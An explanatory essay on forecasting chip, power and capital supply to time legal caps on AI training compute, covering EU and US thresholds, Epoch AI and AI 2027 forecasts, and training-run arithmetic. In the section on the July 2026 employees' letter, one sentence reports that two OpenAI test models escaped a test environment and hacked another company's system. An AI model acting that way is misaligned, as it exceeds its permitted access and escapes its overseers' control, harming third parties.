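# Using forecasts of compute supply to time limits on AI training

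## Background: why limits on training compute depend on forecasts

A limit on training compute is a rule that depends on how much calculation a developer uses to train an AI model. Some limits are already law and require developers to report on, test and secure large models. Others are only proposals, which would forbid training above a stated amount of calculation for a fixed period or until some condition is met. The rationale for these proposals is that AI models have so far become more capable as developers used more calculation to train them, so a ceiling should hold capability back. But a ceiling helps only if governments bring it into force before a developer reaches the capability they worry about. Timing the rule therefore requires forecasts of the supply of chips, the size of the largest training run, how quickly better methods reduce the calculation needed, and the point at which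 the danger begins.

### Compute and its units

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which start out random. During training, a computer feeds data through the model and adjusts the parameters step by step until the output improves. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the kind of arithmetic that most AI training uses). Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. Inference uses the same chips, but a limit on training compute does not restrict it.

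FLOP measures the amount of computation done, and FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measures how fast a chip does it, just as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s for the arithmetic common in AI. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A single A100 would need about a thousand years to perform 10^25 FLOP, the figure that European law uses, and 5,000 of them would need ten or eleven weeks. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another.

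Chips differ in speed, so forecasters convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Nvidia's H100 runs at roughly 1,000 trillion FLOP/s. Its predecessor, the A100, is about 0.3 times as fast in the same number format, so it counts as about 0.3 H100-equivalents. Forecasters also tend to express growth in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, which is 0.6 OOM a year, or a factor of ten every twenty months. Before 2010, it doubled about every two years. They estimate that renting chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, assuming an optimistic rental price and excluding staff and preliminary experiments.

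### Why regulators count operations

Compute appeals to regulators mainly because a developer knows how much a training run will use before it begins. Developers calculate the amount from the model's design and the quantity of training data, and they do this carefully in any case because a large run ties up tens of thousands of chips. Test scores and user numbers are available only once the model exists.

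Training compute is also easy to check from outside. A company that rents out chips can see how many a customer used and for how long without seeing the customer's data or design. Compute is harder to game than a test score because, with a given method, a developer who uses less of it gets a weaker model. Because compute costs money, a rule with a high threshold does not cover universities and small firms.

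A few companies dominate the supply chain for AI chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers use, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines TSMC needs to do so. A government that wants to track or withhold chips therefore has few companies to deal with. American export controls already rely on this concentration, and IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommended in 2026 that the United States tighten its controls on both chips and chip-making equipment and track where American chips go.

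The definition of training is not settled. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large first run, because later fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to its compute. That figure comes from 2024, before developers began to use large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning after pre-training. A recital of the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The difference may not matter much for a reporting requirement when compute grows fourfold a year. It would matter more under a ban, because a developer that has reached the ceiling would have a strong reason to move work into whichever stage the rule leaves out.

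### What a compute threshold can decide

The operations used in training are easy to count, but regulators care about harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish three kinds of threshold by what each measures.

A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be. Other industries have used them for decades. American aviation rules limit the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. A risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable in Britain's nuclear industry. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs further safeguards, such as the ability to give a terrorist working instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. A compute threshold is just a number of operations used in training.

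The closer a threshold sits to actual harm, the harder it is to apply. Risk estimates in aviation can draw on a long record of flights, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that risk estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give a very broad range, when a regulator needs a specific threshold. Evaluators can test capabilities, but only once there is a model to test. Compute can be known early and precisely, but its link to harm depends on three loose correlations: more compute tends to lower a model's loss (its average error on the training task), a lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Any of these can fail. Capabilities sometimes jump while the loss falls smoothly, and the risk from a given capability also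 depends on how many people want to misuse it and how good the defences are.

Koessler and her co-authors recommend a different use for each kind of threshold. Regulators or companies should use risk thresholds to help decide where to set capability thresholds, by tracing how an ability could lead to harm. Capability thresholds should then trigger safeguards, up to and including a pause. Compute should serve as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, but they argue that it should not be used to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

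A compute cap, meaning a threshold above which training is illegal, would use compute in the way Heim and Koessler oppose. Their objection is strong, and the fact that compute is easy to measure does not answer it. But their approach depends on somebody measuring a model's capability in time. If the trained model's existence is itself dangerous, because someone may steal it or because it may act outside its developer's control, an evaluation after training comes late. Heim and Koessler accept that compute may trigger precautionary measures, provided regulators can withdraw them when evaluations show that a model does not need them. They also hold that higher thresholds should carry stricter requirements. They do not propose a cap, but by their logic a ban, as the strictest requirement, should apply well above the thresholds that trigger reporting and should include a way for regulators to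 lift it.

### Duties in law

The thresholds in European and American law trigger duties. None of them makes a training run illegal because of its size.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is classed as a model with systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate models trained with less compute. Providers of models in this class must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The amendments of July 2026 postponed much else in the Act but left the systemic-risk duties unchanged, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. The Commission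 has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

These powers are considerable, but they apply to models on their way to the market. The Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before release, as Huijts points out in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, and a cap would have to cover both.

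In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, describe how they secured them and share the results of safety tests. President Trump rescinded the order, and with it the federal threshold, on 20 January 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, use the same threshold and require developers of models above it to disclose information and report incidents.

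The European threshold is out of date. The Act obliges the Commission to amend it when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, yet the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page, still has 10^25. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that experts and national governments had asked for an update, and he expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration and a critic of a proposed cutoff at 10^25, has put the leading models at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. His figure is a round number from a political argument and shouldn't be treated as a measurement, but it is about what the trend would suggest. At fourfold a year, compute grows a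 hundredfold in a little over three years, and the European threshold dates from 2023. When a threshold serves only as a filter, ignoring the trend leads to some unnecessary paperwork, but a cap set with as little regard for it could take effect at the wrong time.

### From chips to a date

The forecasts that a cap needs form a chain, because each one takes the result of the one before as its starting point.

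It begins with the supply of chips: how many AI chips working data centres hold, in H100-equivalents, and how many more arrive each year. From this one estimates the largest training run, which depends on how much of the stock a single developer can gather in one project and for how many months. Next comes algorithmic progress. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, so a run of a fixed size buys more each year. Multiplying training compute by this gain in efficiency gives effective compute. The fourth step is to judge what level of effective compute produces the dangerous capability, and comparing that level with the forecast gives a date. Last, one subtracts the set-up time, which is the time between deciding on a restriction and having it enforced. In short:

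time left to decide = (OOM to the danger level ÷ OOM of effective compute gained per year) − set-up time

To illustrate the formula with invented inputs, suppose the largest run grows by 0.6 OOM a year, in line with the historical trend, and better algorithms add 0.5 OOM. Effective compute then grows by 1.1 OOM a year. If the danger begins at a hundred times today's level, or 2 OOM away, a developer reaches it in about 22 months. If set-up takes one year, governments have about 10 months to decide.

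The deadline also depends on where danger begins. If it begins at ten times today's effective compute instead of a hundred, the date falls 11 months from now and the decision is already a month overdue. If it begins at a thousand times, governments have nearly 21 months to decide. In this example, a tenfold mistake about the danger level shifts the deadline by 11 months, and such a mistake is easy to make because no one has observed that level.

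### The employees' letter of July 2026

Interest in this kind of calculation rose sharply in the summer of 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,171 signatures by one count, and over 1,300 by the time of IFP's report. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories argue that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Society may need the option to buy time, they say, but no company or country wants to slow down alone, and the tools for doing it together do not exist. They therefore want the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier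 of automated AI development".

The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped from a test environment and hacked into another company's system, as Gold reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter. Meanwhile, the US government had begun to hold back individual models. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities to be similar to those of Anthropic's models. In both cases, the government acted after the models had been built, because of their capabilities.

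The letter proposes no cap or date and does not mention compute. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* makes clear that the signatories do not call for a pause. Some of them go further in their personal comments than the letter does. IFP calls the term "pacing" vague. It proposes naming the kinds of automated research that could cause severe harm, setting thresholds for them, and giving any developer that crosses one reasons to move chips and staff into serving existing models or into safety research. AI might still improve much faster under such a scheme than it does now.

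Even so, the letter bears on two steps of the chain. If AI systems take over AI research, algorithms could improve faster without more chips, and a date based on past rates of progress would then be too late. The evidence that this has started is mixed. IFP cites Anthropic's benchmarking, which puts its recent Mythos models on a new, higher trend, but also independent measurements by the research organisation Epoch AI, which showed no speed-up as of August 2026. The other step is the set-up time. To verify what other countries do with their chips, IFP wants government and industry to develop prototypes, build hardware testbeds and construct a data centre whose workings outsiders can fully verify. An international limit that relies on such technology cannot take effect until the technology works, so the set-up time must include the time engineers need to develop it.

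## Forecasting the supply of chips, power and capital

To estimate the largest training run of 2028, forecasters need to know roughly how many AI chips will be working by then. Some extend past growth, and some add up what the factories in the supply chain can produce. Others work out how large a training run each scarce input, such as power or chips, would allow, and use the smallest of these as their estimate.

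Forecasts of compute supply all need a figure for the chips that already exist, and no company or government publishes one. The fullest public estimate comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database based on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch converts sales into H100-equivalents by comparing the chips' top speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format now common in AI. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

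Most of Epoch's estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch also counts chips when the maker delivers them, which may be some time before a data centre switches them on, and it leaves out smaller manufacturers. An error of a factor of 1.5 is still tolerable for setting a date, because at recent rates the stock grows by that much in about five months.

### Extending past growth

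The simplest method fits a constant yearly growth rate to past figures and extends it into the future. Epoch's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiles public data on more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. By the end of that period, the largest had over 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and used as much power as a medium-sized city. If the trends held, the leading supercomputer in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts (GW) of power, roughly the output of nine large nuclear reactors. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, Epoch's researchers thought companies could probably find the chips and the money but might run short of power.

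The forecast depends a good deal on which trend the forecaster extends. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, and that of all the major designers' chips together has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In two years, a stock of 15 million H100-equivalents would reach 79 million at the lowest of these rates, 94 million at 2.5-fold and 163 million at the highest. A tenfold increase would take 33 months at the lowest rate and 23 at the highest.

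Part of the difference comes from confusing a stock with the yearly additions to it. The 3.3-fold rate describes the whole stock. Epoch AI explains that it includes the surge of 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived and quarterly additions grew about sixfold in a year. A stock cannot grow faster than its additions in the long run, so if additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will slow to the same rate. This seems to be happening. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, and its *Data Insights* of November 2026 gives growth of 2.6-fold over a year. For a forecast that starts now, 2.5-fold (0.4 OOM) a year is therefore a better rate than 3.3-fold.

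Epoch sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, shows up in the sales figures. Single quarters are a poor guide to the trend. Google's TPU shipments came to 976,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. By Epoch's figures, they were still only about a million in the second quarter of 2026, so growth appeared to have stopped, but they doubled to 2 million in the third quarter as Broadcom, which supplies the chips, moved to more powerful models.

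Extrapolation also doesn't explain why growth should continue, so it gives no warning of when growth might end. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that the trends could continue to 2030 and lists what might break them: a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, or a change in how AI is developed, such as the automation of research. A cap on training is a form of tight regulation, and companies that see one coming may order fewer chips. The forecast that justified the cap may therefore no longer hold once governments have announced it.

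### Building up from the supply chain

An AI chip has three parts that are hard to make: the processor, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the advanced packaging. The processor is a die, a small piece that TSMC cuts from a silicon disc called a logic wafer. Stacks of HBM sit next to it and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the memory industry. Advanced packaging joins the dies and the memory on a single base, mostly by a TSMC process called CoWoS.

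A forecaster working from these parts estimates how much of each the factories will produce, divides by the amount one chip needs, and takes the smallest result as the number of chips. Multiplying that number by the chips' speed relative to an H100 gives the output in H100-equivalents. The forecaster then adds the year's output to the existing stock and subtracts retired chips.

Even current chip output has to be estimated, because TSMC reports what it earns from each generation of its manufacturing process but not how many wafers it sells. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components estimates output from this revenue. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from the generation it calls 3-nanometre. At about $20,000 a wafer, that is about 400,000 wafers. TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's capacity at this level, so world output was about 445,000. The research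 firm SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000 wafers for TSMC, which is close enough to suggest that the method works.

For packaging, Epoch relies on analysts' reports of CoWoS capacity at the end of each year. These reports put capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month for 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 for 2024, 65,000 to 75,000 for 2025 and an expected 90,000 to 110,000 for 2026. For memory, Epoch estimates the size of the whole HBM market by dividing a supplier's HBM revenue by its market share. The market was worth about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

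Component figures run most of a quarter ahead of chip sales, because manufacturers use the wafers, memory and packaging some eight to ten weeks before they sell the finished chip. Finished chips can also sit in a warehouse, where no one can train a model on them. At the end of 2025, Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 of its H200 chips, probably for Chinese customers, while it waited for export approval.

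Chip retirements have little effect on the total stock while it is growing fast. If every chip fails after exactly four years and the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, chips sold more than four years ago make up only 2.6% of all chips sold to date. A forecaster who doesn't subtract them therefore overstates the working stock only slightly, which is why Epoch leaves retirements out. Retirements would matter much more if a cap or a collapse in demand stopped new purchases.

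Packaging and memory seem to have limited AI chip production in 2025. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply that year, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. Logic wafers were a softer limit because, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* points out, most of them go into phones and computers, and AI companies could outbid the makers of those devices.

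### The AI 2027 forecast and what happened next

Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (April 2025) is now old enough to check against what has happened since. It supplements *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027, but the part about chip supply rests on public information and depends little on the scenario.

Dean splits growth in supply into more chips and better chips, meaning chips that get more computing power from the same area of silicon. He expected Nvidia's Rubin chip to be six times as fast as the H100 with about 2.4 times the area. Computing power per unit of area would therefore grow 2.5 times over three years, or 1.35 times a year, which matched the historical trend.

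Dean estimates growth in the number of chips by looking at each component in turn. TSMC produced about 2.5 million advanced wafers in 2023, enough for about 70 million chips the size of an H100, at roughly 28 per wafer. AI used about 2 million, or 3%, and Dean concludes that wafers are very unlikely to limit production over the next three years. Packaging and memory were in shorter supply. Suppliers expanded both about 2.5-fold in 2024 and planned to expand them about 1.6-fold a year after that. Dean expects them to beat their plans and double capacity each year, but he divides by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. Chip production, measured by area, therefore grows about 1.65-fold a year. Multiplying this by 1.35 for better chips gives growth in computing power of a little over 2.2-fold a year, and Dean uses 2.25.

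| Dean's forecast | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips produced in the year (million H100-equivalents) | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Stock (million H100-equivalents) | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Cost of ownership per H100-equivalent | $40,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| World spending on AI data centres | $270 billion | $400 billion | $600 billion | $1 trillion |
| Power needed by AI data centres | 9 GW | 15 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW |

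The totals have held up well so far. The 2024 column, a retrospective estimate, was about right, since the entries in Epoch AI's database for the first three quarters of that year add up to 3.4 million H100-equivalents. For 2025, Dean's stock of 18 million is consistent with Epoch's January 2026 figure of more than 15 million. Growth during 2025 was probably faster than Dean expected. He forecast that the stock would slightly more than double, and Epoch estimates that it tripled.

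Supply in 2026 may also be running ahead of Dean's forecast. The five companies in Voronoi's ranking shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If shipments continued to grow 2.5-fold a year, they would add about 33 million in 2026, against Dean's 25 million. This calculation is only illustrative. Shipments in the first half of 2026 may have been below the trend, and the gap is within the error of the data. Still, nothing in the record so far suggests that Dean's forecast was too high, as readers might suspect of a forecast attached to such a dramatic scenario.

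His account of packaging has held up too. Reported CoWoS capacity nearly doubled during 2025, as he assumed. If it reaches the expected level at the end of 2026, average capacity that year will be about 1.6 times that of 2025. But he was wrong about wafers, as were most other forecasters at the time. He expected wafer supply to become the limit only after 2027, when it would slow growth in the number of chips to about 1.25-fold a year. Because chips would also improve, he expected computing power to grow about 1.7-fold a year. Wafers were already short by the spring of 2026.

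### Taking the tightest constraint

A third way of forecasting estimates the largest training run that each input would allow separately, and takes the smallest of these as the forecast. The best-known example is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024). Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, and on that trend the largest run of 2030 would use about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, or 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. Epoch examined whether power, chips, data or communication delays would prevent a run of that size.

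To forecast power needs, for example, Epoch scaled up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Each H100 needs about 1,700 watts once cooling and other equipment are included, so the run needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch expected three changes by 2030 to cut the power needed by a factor of 24: chips would do four times as much work per watt, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would double that again, and training would last three times as long. The larger run would therefore need about 6 GW.

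Epoch then estimated how much power one developer could get. American data centres of all kinds had a capacity of about 40 GW, which might grow to 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would have 8 GW. The trend could therefore just about continue, as long as the company spread the run over several sites.

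| Constraint | What might be available by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several American sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | At most nine months of training | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

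Latency is the time that signals take to pass through the model and between the chips. Training is a series of steps that must run one after another, and larger models need more steps. Only so many steps fit into a few months, however many chips a developer owns, so latency limits the size of a training run, though this limit was far off. Epoch concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would likely be possible by 2030, and that power would probably be the first constraint, followed by chips.

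The ranges are very wide, spanning a factor of 50 for chips and a factor of 100 for power across several sites. A training run can also be much less likely to clear all four limits than to clear any one of them. If each limit had an 80% chance of allowing a given run and the four were independent, the chance that all of them allowed it would be only 41%. In practice they are not independent. A company that expects to run short of power orders fewer chips, chipmakers then see less demand and build fewer factories, and chips are short when the power arrives.

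Epoch also left capital out of its forecast and considered only what was technically feasible. It noted that the outcome would depend on whether companies were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

### From a shortage of power to a shortage of chips

Epoch's prediction about power was right for a while. Power was the most common constraint on AI companies in 2024 and 2025, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS reported that by May 2026 the tightest constraint had shifted to chip production.

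Companies obtained more power than a cautious forecast would have predicted. Epoch AI's 2024 study put growth in the power capacity of AI data centres at about 47% a year, but Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI tripled its own capacity in 2024 and again in 2025. Epoch AI's measurements also show that the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, faster than the total stock of chips has grown.

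Meanwhile, TSMC ran short of advanced manufacturing capacity. It was using about 70% of its 3-nanometre capacity at the start of 2025, but by the end of the year it was running near or above 100% and delaying maintenance to do so. Dean and Epoch had both noted that AI used a small share of advanced wafers and had treated the rest as available. Those wafers were available only as long as AI companies could outbid phone makers. TSMC now reserves some capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices, because it trusts their demand to last. It reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. Nvidia's Rubin and Google's TPUv7 both need the 3-nanometre process, so spare capacity on older production lines is little help.

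Memory supply tightened for a similar reason. AI now uses most of the world's DRAM, the ordinary working memory from which manufacturers build HBM. HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as standard DRAM, so making more of it leaves less DRAM for other buyers. Some DRAM prices rose by more than 600% in 2025. The shortage of packaging capacity, which was the bottleneck in 2023, eased, but analysts reportedly still cut their forecast of Google's 2026 output from four million chips to three million because of it.

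CNAS traces the shortage to decisions chipmakers made years earlier. To be sure of getting enough chips during the pandemic, customers ordered more than they needed. Manufacturers expanded to meet the orders, and then the demand vanished. Memory makers had been through such cycles before, and most of their former competitors had not survived. As a result, TSMC and the large memory companies invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as spending on AI took off.

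Some of the evidence for a shortage comes from executives, who have an interest in telling investors that demand exceeds supply. CNAS also uses the shortage to argue for stricter export controls on China. But prices support its account, since renting an H100 cost more in early 2026 than it had several years earlier, and chips normally become cheaper to rent as they age. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page also included an estimate that demand for running models was growing much faster than the capacity to run them.

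Supply can keep growing during a shortage of this kind. Epoch's October figure of 2.5-fold growth a year covers the months of the shortage. CNAS expected supply to stay tight until at least the end of 2026, and TSMC's chief executive said in April that it would catch up with demand only in 2027. Until it does, extra money mostly raises the price of chips rather than their number.

### Capital

A forecaster can also estimate how many chips companies will buy by dividing their planned spending by the price of a chip. CNAS puts the planned capital expenditure of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at almost $700 billion for 2026, most of it for AI. That is in line with Dean's figure of $600 billion for AI data centres worldwide.

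Total spending and the cost per H100-equivalent are both uncertain. Dean expected the cost, including the data centre around the chip, to fall from $25,000 in 2025 to $15,000 in 2027, but memory prices put upward pressure on it. Epoch AI found that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between the start of 2024 and the end of 2025. If the world spends Dean's $1 trillion in 2027 but the cost stays at $25,000, the money will buy 40 million H100-equivalents instead of his 60 million.

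The spending may be harder to sustain from now on. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reported that the combined capital expenditure of the same five companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to draw down reserves, borrow or issue shares, and would depend more on the confidence of lenders and investors.

But the AI developers that rent the chips are spending much more. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April 2026. If revenue keeps growing at close to that rate, developers will have the capital. Forecasting capital therefore mostly means predicting how useful customers will find the next few models, and counting factories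 doesn't help predict that.

### How long it takes to build

Chips, data centres and power stations take very different lengths of time to build. A gas or solar plant can be ready in under two years, by Epoch's 2024 estimates, and a new transformer can take up to two years to arrive. The most recent American power stations above 3 GW took about five years. New plants also waited about five years on average for a grid connection, and a long-distance transmission line takes about ten. According to CNAS, a new chip factory takes two to four years and sometimes longer, mainly because the clean rooms take so long to build.

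Companies avoid some of these delays by putting data centres next to existing power stations, or by building gas plants on site instead of waiting for a grid connection. These options run out as projects grow. Epoch counted at least 27 American power stations with a capacity above 2.5 GW, but their owners had probably already promised much of the output to other customers. A company that needs 100 MW can look for a site with spare power, while one that needs 5 GW may have to wait for new power stations and power lines.

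Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to a project's lead time. If so, growth slows even if investors remain just as willing to invest. At 2.5-fold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes about 2.5 years. If investors keep committing to a project ten times larger every 2.5 years, but each takes a year longer to build than the last, the finished projects arrive 3.5 years apart and growth falls to about 1.9-fold a year. The rule is very rough, but this illustration gives a reason to expect that a straight extrapolation to 2030 will be too high. Investors could make up for the delay by committing earlier, but they would then have to order each project before seeing what the previous one earned.

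### What forecasters can know two years ahead

Because building takes so long, much of the supply two years from now is already visible. Most new chip factories that will be producing in late 2028 are under construction today or about to be. TSMC had sold its 2-nanometre capacity through 2028 by the spring of 2026, and customers had booked all the capacity of its planned fourth factory in Arizona before construction began. Forecasters can use grid connection queues and transformer orders to estimate the supply of power similarly far ahead.

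These figures are more an upper limit on supply than a prediction, because customers can cancel orders, as they did after the pandemic, and chipmakers can finish factories late. An upper limit is more useful for timing a cap, since the worse mistake is to be surprised by a large training run that comes early.

However, this ceiling could rise quickly without new factories if AI companies took over wafers that now go into phones. AI chips accounted for only about 12% of advanced logic production in 2025. In its 2024 study, Epoch considered the extreme case, in which TSMC devotes all of its advanced capacity to AI chips and the shortages of packaging and memory disappear. The largest possible training run in 2030 would then be about ten times as large. Contracts with other customers make a shift on that scale unlikely within two years, but a forecaster should add some margin for a smaller one.

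Investment, demand and politics are much harder to forecast. Nobody could have predicted from order books two years earlier that Anthropic's revenue would triple in four months. Export policy can also abruptly change which chips get made. In March 2026, when regulation stalled sales of the H200 to China, Nvidia moved its TSMC capacity from that chip to Rubin, for which it had firm American orders.

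War over Taiwan is the largest of these risks. For years, TSMC's factories in Arizona could replace only a fraction of its output in Taiwan. A blockade or an invasion would severely cut the number of chips added each year, though existing chips elsewhere would stay in service. Extrapolating from past trends misses such an event, so a forecast should treat it as a separate scenario, with its own date for when a dangerous training run becomes possible.

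## From the world's chips to the largest training run

A chip forecast covers the world's total computing power, but a cap applies to each training run. Each developer has only a fraction of the world's chips and uses only some of those to train any one model.

### Calculating the size of a run

The basic formula is a multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × duration

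Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's top speed that goes into training the model. The rest is lost while the chip waits for data or engineers repair a fault. Suppose a developer uses 100,000 H100s with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP/s each, at 40% utilisation, for 100 days (8.64 million seconds). The run would use about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 35 times the European threshold. That is a realistic size for early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok-3, which came out that February.

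The same chips can produce quite different totals. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes utilisation of 20–60%, based on past runs, and an H100 top speed of 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic or 1,979 trillion in 8-bit. Combining the lowest values in the example gives 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, and the highest give 10^27. The true range is probably narrower, since a developer that switches to faster 8-bit arithmetic may get a smaller fraction of the top speed.

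Utilisation also depends on the kind of training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts it according to how well each attempt went. Most of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which is inference and uses chips less efficiently. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes utilisation of 15–35% for ordinary training and 5–20% for reinforcement learning at two Chinese developers. A cluster that switches from ordinary training to reinforcement learning therefore performs fewer FLOP a day but costs as much to run. Under a cap expressed in FLOP, a developer could keep its chips busy for longer with reinforcement learning before reaching the cap.

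Developers have also been training for longer. According to Epoch AI, longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. If that third is measured in orders of magnitude, growth would fall from fourfold a year to about 2.5-fold, which is also the current growth rate of chip supply. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips per run.

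### How much of the stock goes into one run

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and perhaps 16 million of them were in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab about a million, and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, 600,000. By these estimates, OpenAI, probably the largest user of the five, had about 11% of the H100-equivalents in operation.

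The estimate for OpenAI is fairly solid. The company disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into a number of chips using the power that each type of server needs. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives a similar figure, 1.64 million. The estimate for Anthropic is weaker because it rests mainly on a memo about Anthropic's capacity that OpenAI, its rival, wrote for investors.

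OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference for its users and research and development (R&D). R&D includes the final training run, which produces the released model, as well as small experiments, generating synthetic data and training models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The share was 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to publish their R&D spending when they went public. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

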